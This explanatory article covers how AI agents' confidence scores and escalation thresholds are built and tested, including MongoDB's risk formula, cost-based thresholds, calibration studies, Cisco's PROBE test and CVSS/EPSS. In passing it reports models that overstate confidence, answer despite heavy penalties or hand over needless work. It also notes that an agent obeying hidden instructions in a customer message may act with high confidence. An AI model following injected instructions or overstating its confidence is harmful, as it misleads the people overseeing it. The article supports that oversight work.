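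The other reason is that different weights often produce similar scores. If X and Y are factors with the same spread, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80 when X and Y are uncorrelated, and 0.93 when X and Y have a correlation of 0.5. When X and Y have a correlation of −0.5, the correlation between the sums is only 0.50, so weights matter more when factors tend to move in opposite directions.

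This suggests that an agent's designers would often do better to look for a more informative factor than to debate whether similarity deserves a weight of 0.30 or 0.25. But Dawes requires that someone choose relevant factors and know whether a higher value of each predicts a better or worse outcome. That direction must also hold whatever the values of the other factors. Similarity to past cases violates this condition if the agent handled those cases badly, because the closest matches may then be the most likely to go wrong.

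The factors must also be on a common scale, which usually means subtracting each factor's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Adjudon's published formula does none of this. If the model probability ranges from 0.90 to 0.95 and similarity ranges from 0.20 to 0.90, the model probability can change the composite by only 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02, while similarity can change it by 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. Similarity then has about ten times as much influence on the ranking, despite its lower weight.

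Even when all the conditions hold, equal weights rank cases but don't give probabilities. Dawes measured success by correlation, which adding 0.1 to every score or halving every score doesn't change. He defended this choice by arguing that most social decisions are comparative. For example, a graduate school with a fixed number of places needs the best applicants but doesn't need to know each one's chance of success.

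If an agent system's reviewers have time to check 100 of the day's 1,000 actions, the operator can send them the 100 with the lowest scores, and a good ranking is enough. Setting a fixed threshold, such as 0.90, also requires knowing the error rate at that score, which a good ranking doesn't provide.

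## Should the stakes be part of the score?

The right threshold depends on the stakes as well as the error rate. An agent that gets 10% of its actions wrong may be good enough to sort support tickets but not to pay refunds. Designers can include the stakes in the score, so that a dangerous action scores lower than a harmless one, or keep the score a probability and raise the threshold when more is at stake.

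### Multiplying confidence by risk

MongoDB folds the stakes into the score:

decision score = confidence × (1 − business risk)

Both inputs run from 0 to 1. The business risk reflects the financial, legal and security harm that an action could do, and MongoDB recommends calculating it with ordinary code or a register of risks. At a decision score of 0.70 or more, the agent acts alone. From 0.40 to 0.69 a person has to approve the action, and below 0.40 the agent halts and a person takes over. MongoDB's refund example goes through all three bands:

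| Step | Confidence | Business risk | Decision score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the request | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.72 | Agent acts |
| Check eligibility | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.42 | Person approves or rejects |
| Pay $500 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.14 | Supervisor takes over |

The formula is simple enough to recompute by hand, and it lets a high risk block an action regardless of confidence. At a risk of 0.85, even complete certainty gives a score of only 0.15, so the agent can't pay the refund. The decision score can never exceed 1 minus the risk, so any action with a risk above 0.30 needs a person, and any action with a risk above 0.60 halts the agent. This limit is useful when agents overstate their confidence, because an agent that reports 100% for a wrong payment would pass any threshold based on confidence alone.

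Once risk is part of the score, nobody can check the score against an error rate. An action with a confidence of 0.9 and a risk of 0.4 gets 0.54, and so does one with a confidence of 0.6 and a risk of 0.1. If the confidence is calibrated, the first kind fails 10% of the time and the second 40%. A batch of actions scoring 0.54 could have almost any success rate from 54% (all with no risk) to 100% (all with a risk of 0.46). Recalibrating the score wouldn't help for long, because the success rate at 0.54 changes whenever the mix of actions does. An operator can still test the confidence input by itself if the logs store it separately, as MongoDB suggests.

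MongoDB's *How Can You Build Trust in Agentic Systems?*, a white paper on the same method, also recommends different thresholds for workflows of different severity. The stakes then count twice, once in the score and once in the threshold. If a bank raised the threshold for financial workflows from 0.70 to 0.85, an action with a risk of only 0.20 would need a confidence of 0.85 / 0.80 = 1.06, which is above the maximum of 1.

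### A threshold derived from costs

The alternative starts from what reviews and errors cost. Let a review cost r and an error cost L, and suppose for now that reviewers catch every error. If an action has a probability p of being right, letting the agent act alone costs (1 − p)L on average, while a review costs r. The agent should act alone when (1 − p)L is less than r, which means

p > 1 − r/L

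If a review costs $5 and an error costs $50, the confidence threshold for skipping review is 0.90. If an error costs $5,000, the threshold rises to 0.999, a level that takes thousands of past cases to verify. An action with a 95% chance of being right has an expected loss of $2.50 in the first case, which is less than the cost of the review. In the second case the expected loss is $250, so the review is worth doing.

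This reasoning is much older than AI agents. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify an input. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, restate the rule as declining whenever the expected loss from the system's best guess exceeds the loss from declining. Chow treated all errors as equally serious, and later researchers extended the rule to errors that differ in seriousness.

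DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, apply it to language-model agents. They prove that 1 − r/L is the only threshold that minimizes the expected cost when the scores are calibrated, and that any constant bias in the scores raises that cost. If scores are 0.05 too high, a threshold of 0.90 is effectively 0.85, and the agent acts alone on $50 actions with an expected loss of up to $7.50, only $2.50 more than the cost of a review. For $5,000 actions, the effective threshold falls from 0.999 to 0.949, and the expected loss can reach $255.

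Keeping the score a probability also lets people with different error costs use the same score. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) proves that any decision maker who wants the highest payoff can safely treat a calibrated prediction as the true probability, whatever the payoffs are. If an action scores 0.95, a department that would lose $50 from an error can let the agent proceed, while one that would lose $5,000 can ask for a review. If the cost of an error later doubles, the operator can change the threshold and keep using the old records of scores and outcomes.

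MongoDB's formula can be translated into the same terms. Its rule for acting alone amounts to a confidence threshold of 0.70 / (1 − risk). Setting this equal to 1 − r/L gives the cost of an error for which each threshold would be the right one:

| Business risk | Confidence needed to act alone | Implied cost of an error, with a $5 review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | $17 |
| 0.10 | 0.78 | $23 |
| 0.20 | 0.88 | $40 |
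| 0.25 | 0.93 | $75 |
| 0.29 | 0.99 | $355 |
| 0.30 | 1.00 | Unlimited |

A $50 error corresponds to a risk of 0.22 and a $5,000 error to a risk of 0.299, so a hundredfold difference in cost covers less than a tenth of the risk scale. Raising the risk rating from 0.2 to 0.3 changes the implied cost of an error from $40 to infinity. The white paper calls the risk score a "weighted heuristic", so there is little reason to expect its values to follow this relationship between risk and cost.

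The cost-based rule requires someone to supply r and L, which Franc and colleagues note is hard when errors and reviews have different units, such as patients harmed and minutes of staff time. They analyze two alternatives. An operator can set a maximum loss from errors among the accepted cases and automate as much as possible within it, or set a minimum share of cases to automate and minimize the loss from errors among them. Franc and colleagues prove that the best strategy in all three versions is to accept the cases whose expected loss is below some cutoff.

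If errors differ in size, a team should rank actions for review by expected loss, (1 − p)L, not by confidence alone. A $5,000 action with a 98% chance of being right has an expected loss of $100, while a $50 action with a 60% chance has an expected loss of $20. A team with time for only one review should review the $5,000 action. Like MongoDB's score, expected loss combines confidence and stakes in a single number, but it is in dollars, so an operator can compare a month's predicted losses with the actual ones.

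### When reviewers miss errors

Real reviewers don't catch everything. If they catch a share d of the errors, a review prevents an average loss of only (1 − p)dL, and the threshold becomes

p > 1 − r/(dL)

If a $5 review catches only half of all errors, the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.80 for $50 errors and from 0.999 to 0.998 for $5,000 errors. A review that misses errors prevents less loss, so it is worth its cost for fewer actions. Reviewers who reject correct actions lower the threshold further, because the cost of those rejections adds to the review cost r.

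The share of errors a reviewer catches can be low. In three experiments reported in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person working with a team of AI agents detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents. These figures understate how well the person reviewed, because the agents had already caught some of the errors. In user studies of a computer-using agent, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people checking a log of its steps missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully change their accuracy. An operator should therefore measure d by planting known errors, because asking reviewers how sure they are won't reveal it.

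How much a reviewer catches also depends on effort. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check drafts against financial statements. Looking up a line took 3 minutes, and each missed error lost 10 hours. The model caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Checking all nine lines takes 27 minutes, so it saves time on average compared with no check when more than 27 / 600 = 4.5% of drafts contain an error.

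But a single lookup is worth doing once the error rate exceeds 3 / (0.32 × 600) = 1.6%, and it remains a better choice than the full check up to about 5.9%. The exact cutoffs are uncertain because the catch rates come from 25 faulty drafts per level of effort, but a system with only "review" and "no review" would miss the better option between them.

When errors are expensive, an action can still be too risky after review. If an action has a 95% chance of being right, an error costs $5,000 and reviewers catch half of all errors, the expected loss after review is still $125. If that is too much, the system needs a third option besides acting on its own or sending the action to review.

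Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), analyzed a choice among three options with LookOut, a program that offered to schedule meetings mentioned in emails. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted help, then acted, asked, or did nothing. Each option has one value if the user wants help and another if not, and the program picks the option with the highest expected value. Suppose the values are:

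| Option | User wants help | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Act | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Doing nothing is best below a probability of 0.14, asking between 0.14 and 0.60, and acting above 0.60. Horvitz points out that these thresholds depend on context. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying if the user is concentrating on something else, and lowering its value from 0.2 to 0 to reflect this raises the threshold for acting from 0.60 to 0.71.

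The same method produces act, ask and halt bands for an agent. Suppose a $5 review catches half of all errors, and a person can instead do the whole task for $40 without making any:

| Cost of an error | Agent acts alone | Person reviews | Person takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | Above 0.80 | Up to 0.80 | Never |
| $500 | Above 0.98 | 0.86 to 0.98 | Below 0.86 |
| $5,000 | Above 0.998 | 0.986 to 0.998 | Below 0.986 |

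At a confidence of 0.95, the agent pays a $50 refund without review, a reviewer checks a $500 refund, and a person handles a $5,000 refund from the start. The outcome resembles MongoDB's, but each boundary follows from a cost that someone can dispute and correct.

### Who applies the threshold

An operator could also tell the agent how serious different errors would be and let it decide when to ask a person. In tests, models have done this badly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight language models decisions such as whether to approve a loan, along with evidence of how accurate a prediction would be. They estimated the accuracy at which each model handed half of its decisions to a person. It ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for two models, so these two would hand over more than half of their decisions even if their predictions were perfect.

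When an error costs four times as much as a review, an AI should act on its own only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Without being told the costs, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly between acting and asking 62% of the time. Stating the costs raised this to only 64%, but adding extended reasoning as well raised it to 79%. For GPT-5-mini, costs and more reasoning together raised the figure from 65% to 87%. A version of Qwen trained to do the calculation step by step was almost always right when the prompt stated the accuracy. When the prompt didn't, the model estimated it, usually too high, and chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time at this cost ratio.

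*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost up to 100, and declining to answer earned 0. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, but the models still answered almost every question. Models may still use their confidence when deciding whether to answer, since *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that stated confidence helped predict which questions four models declined. The failure therefore seems to lie in adjusting to the penalty.

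Applying the threshold to each model's stated confidence outside the model, with one comparison in ordinary code, improved the average result at high penalties for all ten models. However, every model's average was still below zero, so declining every question would have done better. The models were so overconfident that many wrong answers passed even the correct threshold.

### Checking a recommendation and authorizing an action

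AWS distinguishes between checking whether the agent is right, which is what review has meant so far, and deciding whether to allow a risky action at all. The agent's confidence helps a person who is checking a recommendation, because a low score suggests that the recommendation may be wrong. AWS considers confidence less useful to a person authorizing an action, since the agent is unlikely to propose an action it believes is wrong.

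That argument goes a little too far, because agents do propose actions they are unsure about. The stronger reason is that confidence doesn't measure whether the action should be taken. The agent in MongoDB's example may be 95% sure that it has calculated the $500 refund correctly, but the supervisor has to decide whether the company should pay it. If a fraudster has hidden instructions in the customer's message, the agent may be very confident because it is following them.

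For authorizations, AWS recommends signals that don't come from the agent: whether the action is unusual for that agent, whether it complies with policy, and whether the request shows signs of manipulation. It also recommends focusing automated evaluation on what a reviewer can't easily check in the time available. A decision score of 0.14 would help neither reviewer much, because it doesn't show whether the agent was unsure or the action was dangerous. However, MongoDB sends the full history of the run along with the task.

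The cost formula covers only the first kind of review, since it puts a price on mistakes. Permission belongs in a separate gate.

### Calibration where errors are expensive

The formula also needs a score that is accurate for the expensive actions, not just on average. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, all scored 0.999, and 10 fail. The score is perfectly calibrated. But suppose an error costs $50 for 9,900 of these actions and $5,000 for the other 100, and all 10 failures are among the 100. Based on the score, the expected loss on the expensive actions is 100 × 0.001 × $5,000 = $500. The actual loss is $50,000, and reviewing all 100 would have cost $500.

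The threshold is therefore only correct if the score is calibrated at each level of stakes:

P(right | score = c, cost of an error = L) = c

One reason to expect violations is that high-stakes cases are often rarer and more complicated than routine ones, so designers have less data on them. For example, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested how well three chatbots judged the urgency of respiratory problems. ChatGPT-5.5 gave acceptable advice in 84% of the high-risk cases and 91% of the others. The figures were 72% and 87% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 62% and 82% for Grok 4.1.

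The study measured accuracy, not confidence. But if all of Grok's answers were given a confidence score of 75%, its average accuracy, that score would imply a 25% error rate in high-risk cases, where the actual rate was 38%. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found that a consumer health tool did even worse, underestimating the urgency of 52% of emergencies. The tool recognized classic emergencies such as strokes, so a test limited to those would have missed the problem.

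Recalibrating the score can't fix this by itself. It also left the overconfidence at late steps essentially unchanged in Lin and colleagues' experiment. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns 0.8 confidence to every question and makes all its mistakes by confusing minutes with hours. To lower the score only for questions about time, the system needs another input, such as the type of question.

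Such differences can also affect common cases. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* examined 48 combinations of language models and datasets. In 18 of them, the calibration error in the worst region was at least 0.06 higher than the overall calibration error, and that region contained 41% of the test cases on average. Recalibrating on the score alone often worsened calibration for cases where it had been good.

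An operator who finds that refunds are less reliable than their scores imply can set a separate threshold for them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposed this for classifiers, after showing that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors. If refunds need a 95% success rate and only those scored 0.98 or higher reach it, 0.98 becomes the refund threshold, while other actions keep theirs. This works only if higher-scoring refunds succeed more often.

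## Do hand-weighted scores match actual error rates?

A cost-based threshold only works if the score is close to the true success rate. Designers who choose the weights by hand can't know whether the score is that close until they compare scores with outcomes. Triage Warden, Layerup and Adjudon make claims about the accuracy or reliability of their scores but publish little evidence from real cases.

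### What builders publish

Triage Warden's table of "expected accuracy" lists about 90% of verdicts as correct at a confidence of 0.9, 80% at 0.8 and 70% at 0.7. The table includes no outcome data, so these figures are goals rather than results. The documentation names a metric that operators can use to track accuracy in each score band on their own cases. However, it advises them to log false positives and review a sample of low-confidence verdicts, and neither would catch a phishing email that the agent confidently calls harmless. Operators would also have to review a sample of verdicts scored 0.9 to check whether about 90% are correct.

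The documentation also gives two point values for a failed authentication check, 0.20 in the table of factors and 0.15 in the worked example. The same email could therefore get two different scores, and at most one can equal the success rate.

Layerup tests whether scores stay stable between versions of an insurer's underwriting rules. It limits changes to individual scores and the average, and it blocks a new version if the share of cases in any review tier shifts by more than 5 percentage points. The test compares the agent's recommendations with historical outcomes, but it compares the scores only with earlier scores. If every score is 10 points too high, the test still passes as long as the error stays the same. Correcting the error by lowering every score 10 points would fail the test and delay the release until the insurer certified a new baseline. Layerup publishes an ECE of 0.8% for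 its disability insurance agent, but the cases were synthetic and the figure is hard to reconcile with the agent's other results.

Adjudon says its score "becomes more accurate over time" without manual calibration as the store of past decisions grows, but its product page doesn't compare scores with outcomes. A growing store could also inflate the scores. If the similarity factor depends on the closest past decision, adding decisions can raise it but never lower it, so more decisions pass the threshold even if the agent makes as many mistakes as before.

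Some builders do publish the comparison. *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025) reports an ECE of 0.325 for an assistant's raw confidence scores. Isotonic regression, a recalibration method that fits a rising step function to known outcomes, reduced it to 0.164. The paper calls the raw scores overconfident and their ranking poor, but its figures don't support both claims. If the scores were too high throughout, at least 32.5% of the answers were wrong, and a useless ranking would leave the error rate about that high at every level of coverage. The reported average over all levels was only 7.9%, so either the ranking was good or many of the scores were not too high.

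These results are for the assistant's raw confidence, so they are not direct evidence about hand-chosen weights. To provide direct evidence, a builder has to publish the formula, the weights and the outcomes together, as Cisco did for its Wi-Fi diagnostic tool, PROBE.

### Cisco's test of a composite score

*Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* tests PROBE on 87 packet captures from company networks, each containing a confirmed connection failure. A packet capture is a recording of the messages, or frames, that a device and a network exchange. Two experts reviewed 17 of the captures and one expert reviewed each of the others, for a total of 104 capture–reviewer pairs.

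Claude Sonnet 4.5 examines each capture three times, with different instructions and three proposed diagnoses per run. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from another company, gives a second opinion. Claude Opus 4.1 then compares the best proposals with the capture and the expert's notes, and writes the final diagnosis. The composite score uses only the proposals:

score = 0.30 × evidence + 0.225 × frame stability + 0.225 × verdict stability + 0.25 × agreement between models

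The evidence score is the share of cited frames that exist in the capture, multiplied by the share of evidence items that the model marks as supporting its verdict. Frame stability measures how much the decisive frames overlap across the three runs. Verdict stability is the share of runs that give the most common verdict. PROBE measures agreement between models by averaging a verdict score (1 if Sonnet and Llama reach the same verdict, 0 if they don't) with the overlap between their decisive frames.

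The paper also lists weights of 0.40 for evidence, 0.30 for stability and 0.30 for agreement between models, which would give different scores. PROBE appears to have used the formula above, because the lowest score in the test was exactly 0.075. When three runs give three different verdicts, verdict stability is 1/3 and adds 0.225 / 3 = 0.075 to the score.

PROBE is supposed to accept a diagnosis automatically if it scores 0.70 or more and send the rest to a person. All 103 scores fell below that threshold, ranging from 0.075 to 0.625 with an average of 0.293, so every case would have gone to a person. The paper's "96% auto-accept rate" apparently refers to the share of final diagnoses that were correct. Treating the composite score as a probability gives an ECE of at least 0.96 − 0.293 = 0.67 for the final diagnoses.

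A score that is too low everywhere could still rank the cases well. The Cisco team tested this too, and compared the composite with the model's stated confidence:

| Score | Predicted output | Error rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | One draft by Sonnet | 16.3% | 0.57 |
| Composite | Majority choice of the three runs | 25.0% | 0.55 |
| Composite | Final diagnosis by Opus | 4.0% | 0.41 |

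Stated confidence was exactly 0.95 in 71% of the drafts and 86% of the final diagnoses. The 0.95 figure happens to be close to the final diagnoses' success rate of 96%, but a nearly constant score can't help anyone find the 4% that were wrong.

The composite was meant to do better by relying on observable signals, but none of the three AUROCs is clearly different from guessing. With about 26 errors among 104 cases, an uninformative score would get an AUROC between 0.37 and 0.63 in 95% of such tests. With 4 errors among 100, the range is 0.21 to 0.79. The results for the majority choice therefore rule out a score that predicts errors well, but not a weakly useful one, and the AUROC of 0.41 doesn't show that higher scores went with more errors.

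The test also depends on what counts as an error. The majority choice missed the connection failure in 52 of the 104 cases (50%), yet the calibration test counted only 25% of its diagnoses as wrong. At least a quarter of all cases therefore counted as right despite a wrong verdict. The team probably judged correctness by whether the diagnosis cited the right frames, as its main quality measure does. In six cases, a single draft cited exactly the right frames and still failed to recognize the problem. Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus also helped write the reference answers, which introduces a further bias and may make the 4% error rate too low.

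### Why the composite failed

The runs often agreed on the same wrong verdict. A single draft missed 21% of the failures by reporting no problem or insufficient evidence, and the majority choice of three runs missed 50%. In the three worst cases, all the proposals from both models agreed on a wrong diagnosis. If the runs and the two models agree completely, the composite score is 0.225 + 0.225 + 0.25 = 0.70, which is enough for automatic acceptance even if the evidence score is 0.

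Agreement between attempts can be a much better sign of correctness in other settings. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) measured how consistently a model gives the same answer over ten attempts. In one comparison of four models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, this measure had an AUROC between 0.865 and 0.919. Agreement is informative when wrong answers vary, as they tend to in arithmetic, where ten attempts rarely produce the same wrong number. In diagnosis, though, cautious models make the same mistake by defaulting to "no problem found". PROBE may have encouraged this, since one of its three instructions to the model was to abstain if it couldn't prove a cause. Verdict stability is also a coarse measure with three runs, because it can only be 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

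Lin and colleagues list false consensus as a source of uncertainty in multi-agent systems, and suggest addressing it by arbitration or by keeping dissenting views. In PROBE, Opus is the arbiter. According to the Cisco team, outvoted proposals had often identified the failure, and Opus could recover them by checking the capture. This improved the diagnoses but not the score, which still reflected agreement among the drafts.

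The evidence factor was also far too low. Of the 103 composite scores, 92 were below 0.5, and in all 92 the evidence factor was below its own threshold. The team blames the prompt, which often failed to get the models to mark any evidence as supporting a verdict of "no problem" or "insufficient evidence". But the majority choice gave one of those verdicts in only 52 cases, so this doesn't explain at least 40 of the low scores. A low evidence factor also can't explain the poor ranking by itself, because lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change the AUROC.

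The final diagnoses contained only four errors, which is too few for a useful test because each one accounts for a quarter of the AUROC. The team considers this good news, since Opus corrected the drafts so well that there was almost nothing left to predict, but that is evidence that Opus worked well rather than that the score did. Having so few errors makes the AUROC imprecise but doesn't push it toward 0.5, so a good score could still have done well. Four errors are also too few to establish that accuracy was the same at every score, as the team believes. If the 100 cases are sorted into four groups by score, each group contains one error on average.

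A more basic mismatch is that the composite rates the drafts, but Opus then writes a new diagnosis that the score doesn't examine. PROBE partly allows for this with a veto, which sends a case to a person whenever the runs' majority verdict disagrees with the final diagnosis. But the majority missed half of the failures, so if Opus recognized nearly all of them, the veto alone would have sent about half of the cases to a person, most of them with a correct final diagnosis.

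### Does the score measure difficulty instead?

The Cisco team concludes that the composite score shows how difficult a capture is, not whether the diagnosis is right. They interpret a low score as a sign that a recording has ambiguous or missing evidence, and say an expert should review it because it could improve future models. This is a plausible way to use disagreement between models, but the data provide little support for it.

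Models usually make more mistakes on harder cases, so if the composite measured difficulty, it should predict which drafts contain errors. Its AUROC was only 0.55, even though there were enough errors for this test and Opus had not yet corrected them. The three cases with a unanimous wrong diagnosis also suggest that the composite doesn't measure difficulty. They were among the hardest in the collection, but complete agreement would have made them look easy.

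The team has no separate measure of difficulty to compare with the composite score, so calling low-scoring cases difficult only means that the models disagreed or cited little supporting evidence. A cutoff of 0.5 would label 92 of the 103 cases difficult, which gives an expert little help in deciding where to start. The dataset also contains no captures for which "insufficient evidence" is the correct answer, although the team gives truncated recordings as a typical example of a difficult case.

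The 17 captures that two experts reviewed could provide an independent check. If low scores mark difficult captures, the experts should disagree more often on those. The team also plans to cut existing recordings off just before the failure, which would allow another check, because each shortened recording should score lower than the complete one. But this would be a weak test, because the diagnosis of a shortened recording could still be consistent and well supported if all the models correctly reported that the evidence was missing.

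Until such a test succeeds, it is doubtful whether the score is worth its cost. The full system costs $0.475 per capture, while one draft followed by Opus costs $0.387 and produces diagnoses of about the same quality. The team justifies the extra cost largely by the agreement signals.

### CVSS: a severity score checked against attacks

PROBE's test has about a hundred cases. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a hand-weighted score used in computer security, has hundreds of thousands of cases, along with records of what attackers later did. CVSS rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. An assessor answers fixed questions, such as whether an attack requires the user to do something and whether it would expose data, and a formula turns the answers into a Base score.

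NIST (2022), the US standards agency, examined this formula because critics had called it unintuitive and the specification doesn't justify it. The agency compared the formula with the recorded opinions of the experts who maintain CVSS and found an average difference of 0.13 points, well within the 0.5 points that the specification allows. The formula therefore accurately summarizes expert opinion about severity, but this comparison doesn't show whether attackers exploit the flaws that experts consider severe.

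The CVSS Base score measures severity, not risk, according to the *cvss v40 user guide* (2023). A score of 9.8 does not mean a 98% chance of an attack, so comparing scores with attacks cannot show that CVSS is miscalibrated. The comparison can show what happens when organizations use a severity score to decide what to fix first, as many do.

Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* tests the common rule of fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or higher. The rule selects 50.7% of about 239,000 published flaws and covers 74.6% of those that attackers exploited in the following 30 days. Attackers exploited only about 6% of the selected flaws in that period, but these figures imply a rate of about 2% for flaws scoring below 7, so high scores do identify riskier flaws.

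Empirical Security develops a competing score, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. When the cutoff is set to cover a similar share of exploited flaws, EPSS selects 6% of all flaws, and attackers exploited 47% of those.

Unlike CVSS, EPSS gets its weights from records of which flaws attackers have exploited. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) describes the first version, a regression formula with 16 variables that is simple enough for a spreadsheet. Later versions use machine learning and more than 1,000 variables, including the CVSS ratings themselves, the software's vendor, the flaw's age, online mentions and any published attack code. EPSS updates its scores daily as new evidence appears.

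The comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement comes from learned weights. A designer who gave "attack code is public" a large weight by hand might close part of the gap. But adjusting weights can't make up for missing factors, and *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), which describes the third version of EPSS, concludes that CVSS doesn't capture all the factors that drive exploitation.

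Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) compared the two scores in *Ties at the Top*, independently of EPSS's developer. They reconstructed each score as it stood 30 days after a flaw's publication and selected the top 5% of flaws by each. They counted how many of the selected flaws the US cybersecurity agency CISA added to its catalog of exploited flaws over the next 180 days.

| Publication date of flaws | Flaws | Later in catalog | Caught by CVSS | Caught by EPSS | Expected from a random 5% |
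|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March–December 2025 | 38,368 | 40 | 5 | 16 | 2 |
| January–March 2026 | 15,141 | 11 | 4 | 3 | 0.6 |

EPSS did much better in the first period, but it still missed 24 of the 40 flaws. The early 2026 results are too close to show which score did better, partly because so many flaws have the same CVSS score. In the 2025 group, 241 flaws scored above 9.8, and 3,743 flaws with a score of exactly 9.8 were tied for the remaining 1,678 places. Martinuz and Ceravolo filled these places by publication date. Depending on the choice among the tied flaws, CVSS could have caught from 3 to 9 in 2025 and from 1 to 5 in 2026. Triage Warden's cap can create the same problem for an operator who has time to check only some of the emails scored 0.99.

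Hand-made scores also depend on who does the rating. A week after one security flaw was published in December 2025, it had a CVSS score of 9.9 from an outside provider. By day 30, the US government's vulnerability database had added its own score of 8.8, which took precedence and moved the flaw out of the top 5%. Over the same period, the flaw's EPSS score rose from 0.035 to 0.638, and in March 2026 CISA listed it as exploited.

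Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) judge EPSS less favorably in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, concluding that it rarely predicts exploitation. They compared four scoring systems on 600 flaws in Microsoft products, and separately traced the EPSS scores of flaws in CISA's catalog. Fewer than 20% of the flaws in the catalog had ever passed an EPSS score of 50% before CISA listed them. CVSS tended to give the exploited flaws high scores.

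A low score for a flaw that attackers later exploit can still be accurate. If 100 flaws each have a 10% chance of exploitation, about ten will be exploited, and a perfectly calibrated score will have given each of them 10%. Exploitation is also rare, and NIST's *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025) cites a study that found evidence of it for only 5% of flaws. High CVSS scores for exploited flaws are weak evidence that CVSS predicts exploitation, because about half of all flaws score 7 or higher.

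Comparing EPSS scores with exploitation rates in each score band would show whether the two match. The fifth version, released in June 2026, includes refinements meant to bring the probabilities closer to observed rates. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, Empirical Security's announcement, reports how well the model ranks flaws, on a scale where guessing gets about 0.025 and a perfect model gets 1. The new version scores 0.633, up from 0.514. Although EPSS is fitted to outcomes, the announcement includes no calibration figure, so users can't tell from it whether attackers exploit 10% of the flaws scored 0.10.

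## Do weights learned from outcomes give better numbers?

A designer with a log of past cases can fit the weights to the outcomes, as Empirical Security does for EPSS. This changes only the score, whereas Hathidara trained the model itself to produce better numbers. Learned weights often work well on cases like those in the log, but they can fail badly on others, and in one published test a fitted model did worse than the hand-weighted rule it had replaced.

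### How logistic regression sets the weights

The most common method is logistic regression. It multiplies each factor fᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds the results to a constant b, and converts the sum into a probability:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + Σ wᵢfᵢ))

The sum is in log-odds, so this is the same calculation that adds up evidence about a suspicious email, except that past outcomes determine b and the weights. The computer searches for the values with the lowest log loss:

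log loss = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ log cᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − cᵢ)]

Here cᵢ is the score of past case i and yᵢ is its outcome, as in the Brier score. Log loss is also lowest on average when the scores equal the true probabilities, but it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A wrong action scored 0.60 adds 0.9 to the sum, and one scored 0.99 adds 4.6.

Suppose an agent has processed 200 refunds. It got 90 right out of the 100 where the customer's file was complete, and 60 right out of the 100 where something was missing. With one factor that is 1 for a complete file and 0 otherwise, the best fit is b = 0.41 and w = 1.79, which gives scores of 0.90 and 0.60. The average score is 0.75, the same as the success rate for all 200 refunds. Ordinary logistic regression always produces this match on its training cases, so its scores reflect the success rate in those cases.

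Fitting also reduces double counting. Suppose the designer adds a second factor that is 1 for the same 100 refunds. If the weights were calculated separately, each would be 1.79 and the score would rise to 0.98. Logistic regression fits the weights together, so they add up to 1.79 and the score stays at 0.90. It can also give a factor a negative weight, whereas Dawes's equal weights require the designer to know each factor's direction in advance. But it doesn't find combinations of factors, so the designer has to add a factor for each combination that matters, such as similarity to cases the agent handled well.

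With few cases, the best-fitting weights can be extreme. If a factor was present in only five past cases and all five went well, the log loss keeps falling as the weight grows, and the score for such cases approaches 1. Regularization prevents this by adding a penalty for large weights. The penalty is λΣwᵢ² in ridge regression and λΣ|wᵢ| in the lasso, where λ sets its strength. The lasso can reduce weights to exactly zero, so it can also drop factors from the score.

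Suppose the score without the rare factor is 0.50, and the computer minimizes the total log loss plus w²/2, where w is the factor's weight. After five successes in five cases with the factor, the score is 0.76 instead of 1. After 50 successes in 50 cases, it is 0.94. Developers usually choose the penalty strength, λ, by testing several values on cases they left out of the fitting.

IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, is a well-known early example of learned weights. Watson generated many candidate answers to each question, and many programs scored the evidence for each candidate. IBM's researchers described in 2012 how logistic regression, trained on old questions with known answers, merged these scores into one confidence, which helped determine whether Watson buzzed. *UQLM* (2025) describes a software package that gives developers something similar.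 It averages several confidence signals, using default weights, weights set by the user, or weights tuned to past outcomes.

### Recalibrating a finished score

A developer who already has a score can keep its formula and fit a map from the score to success rates. Platt scaling, introduced in 1999, is a logistic regression with the score c as its only factor:

recalibrated score = 1 / (1 + e^−(αc + β))

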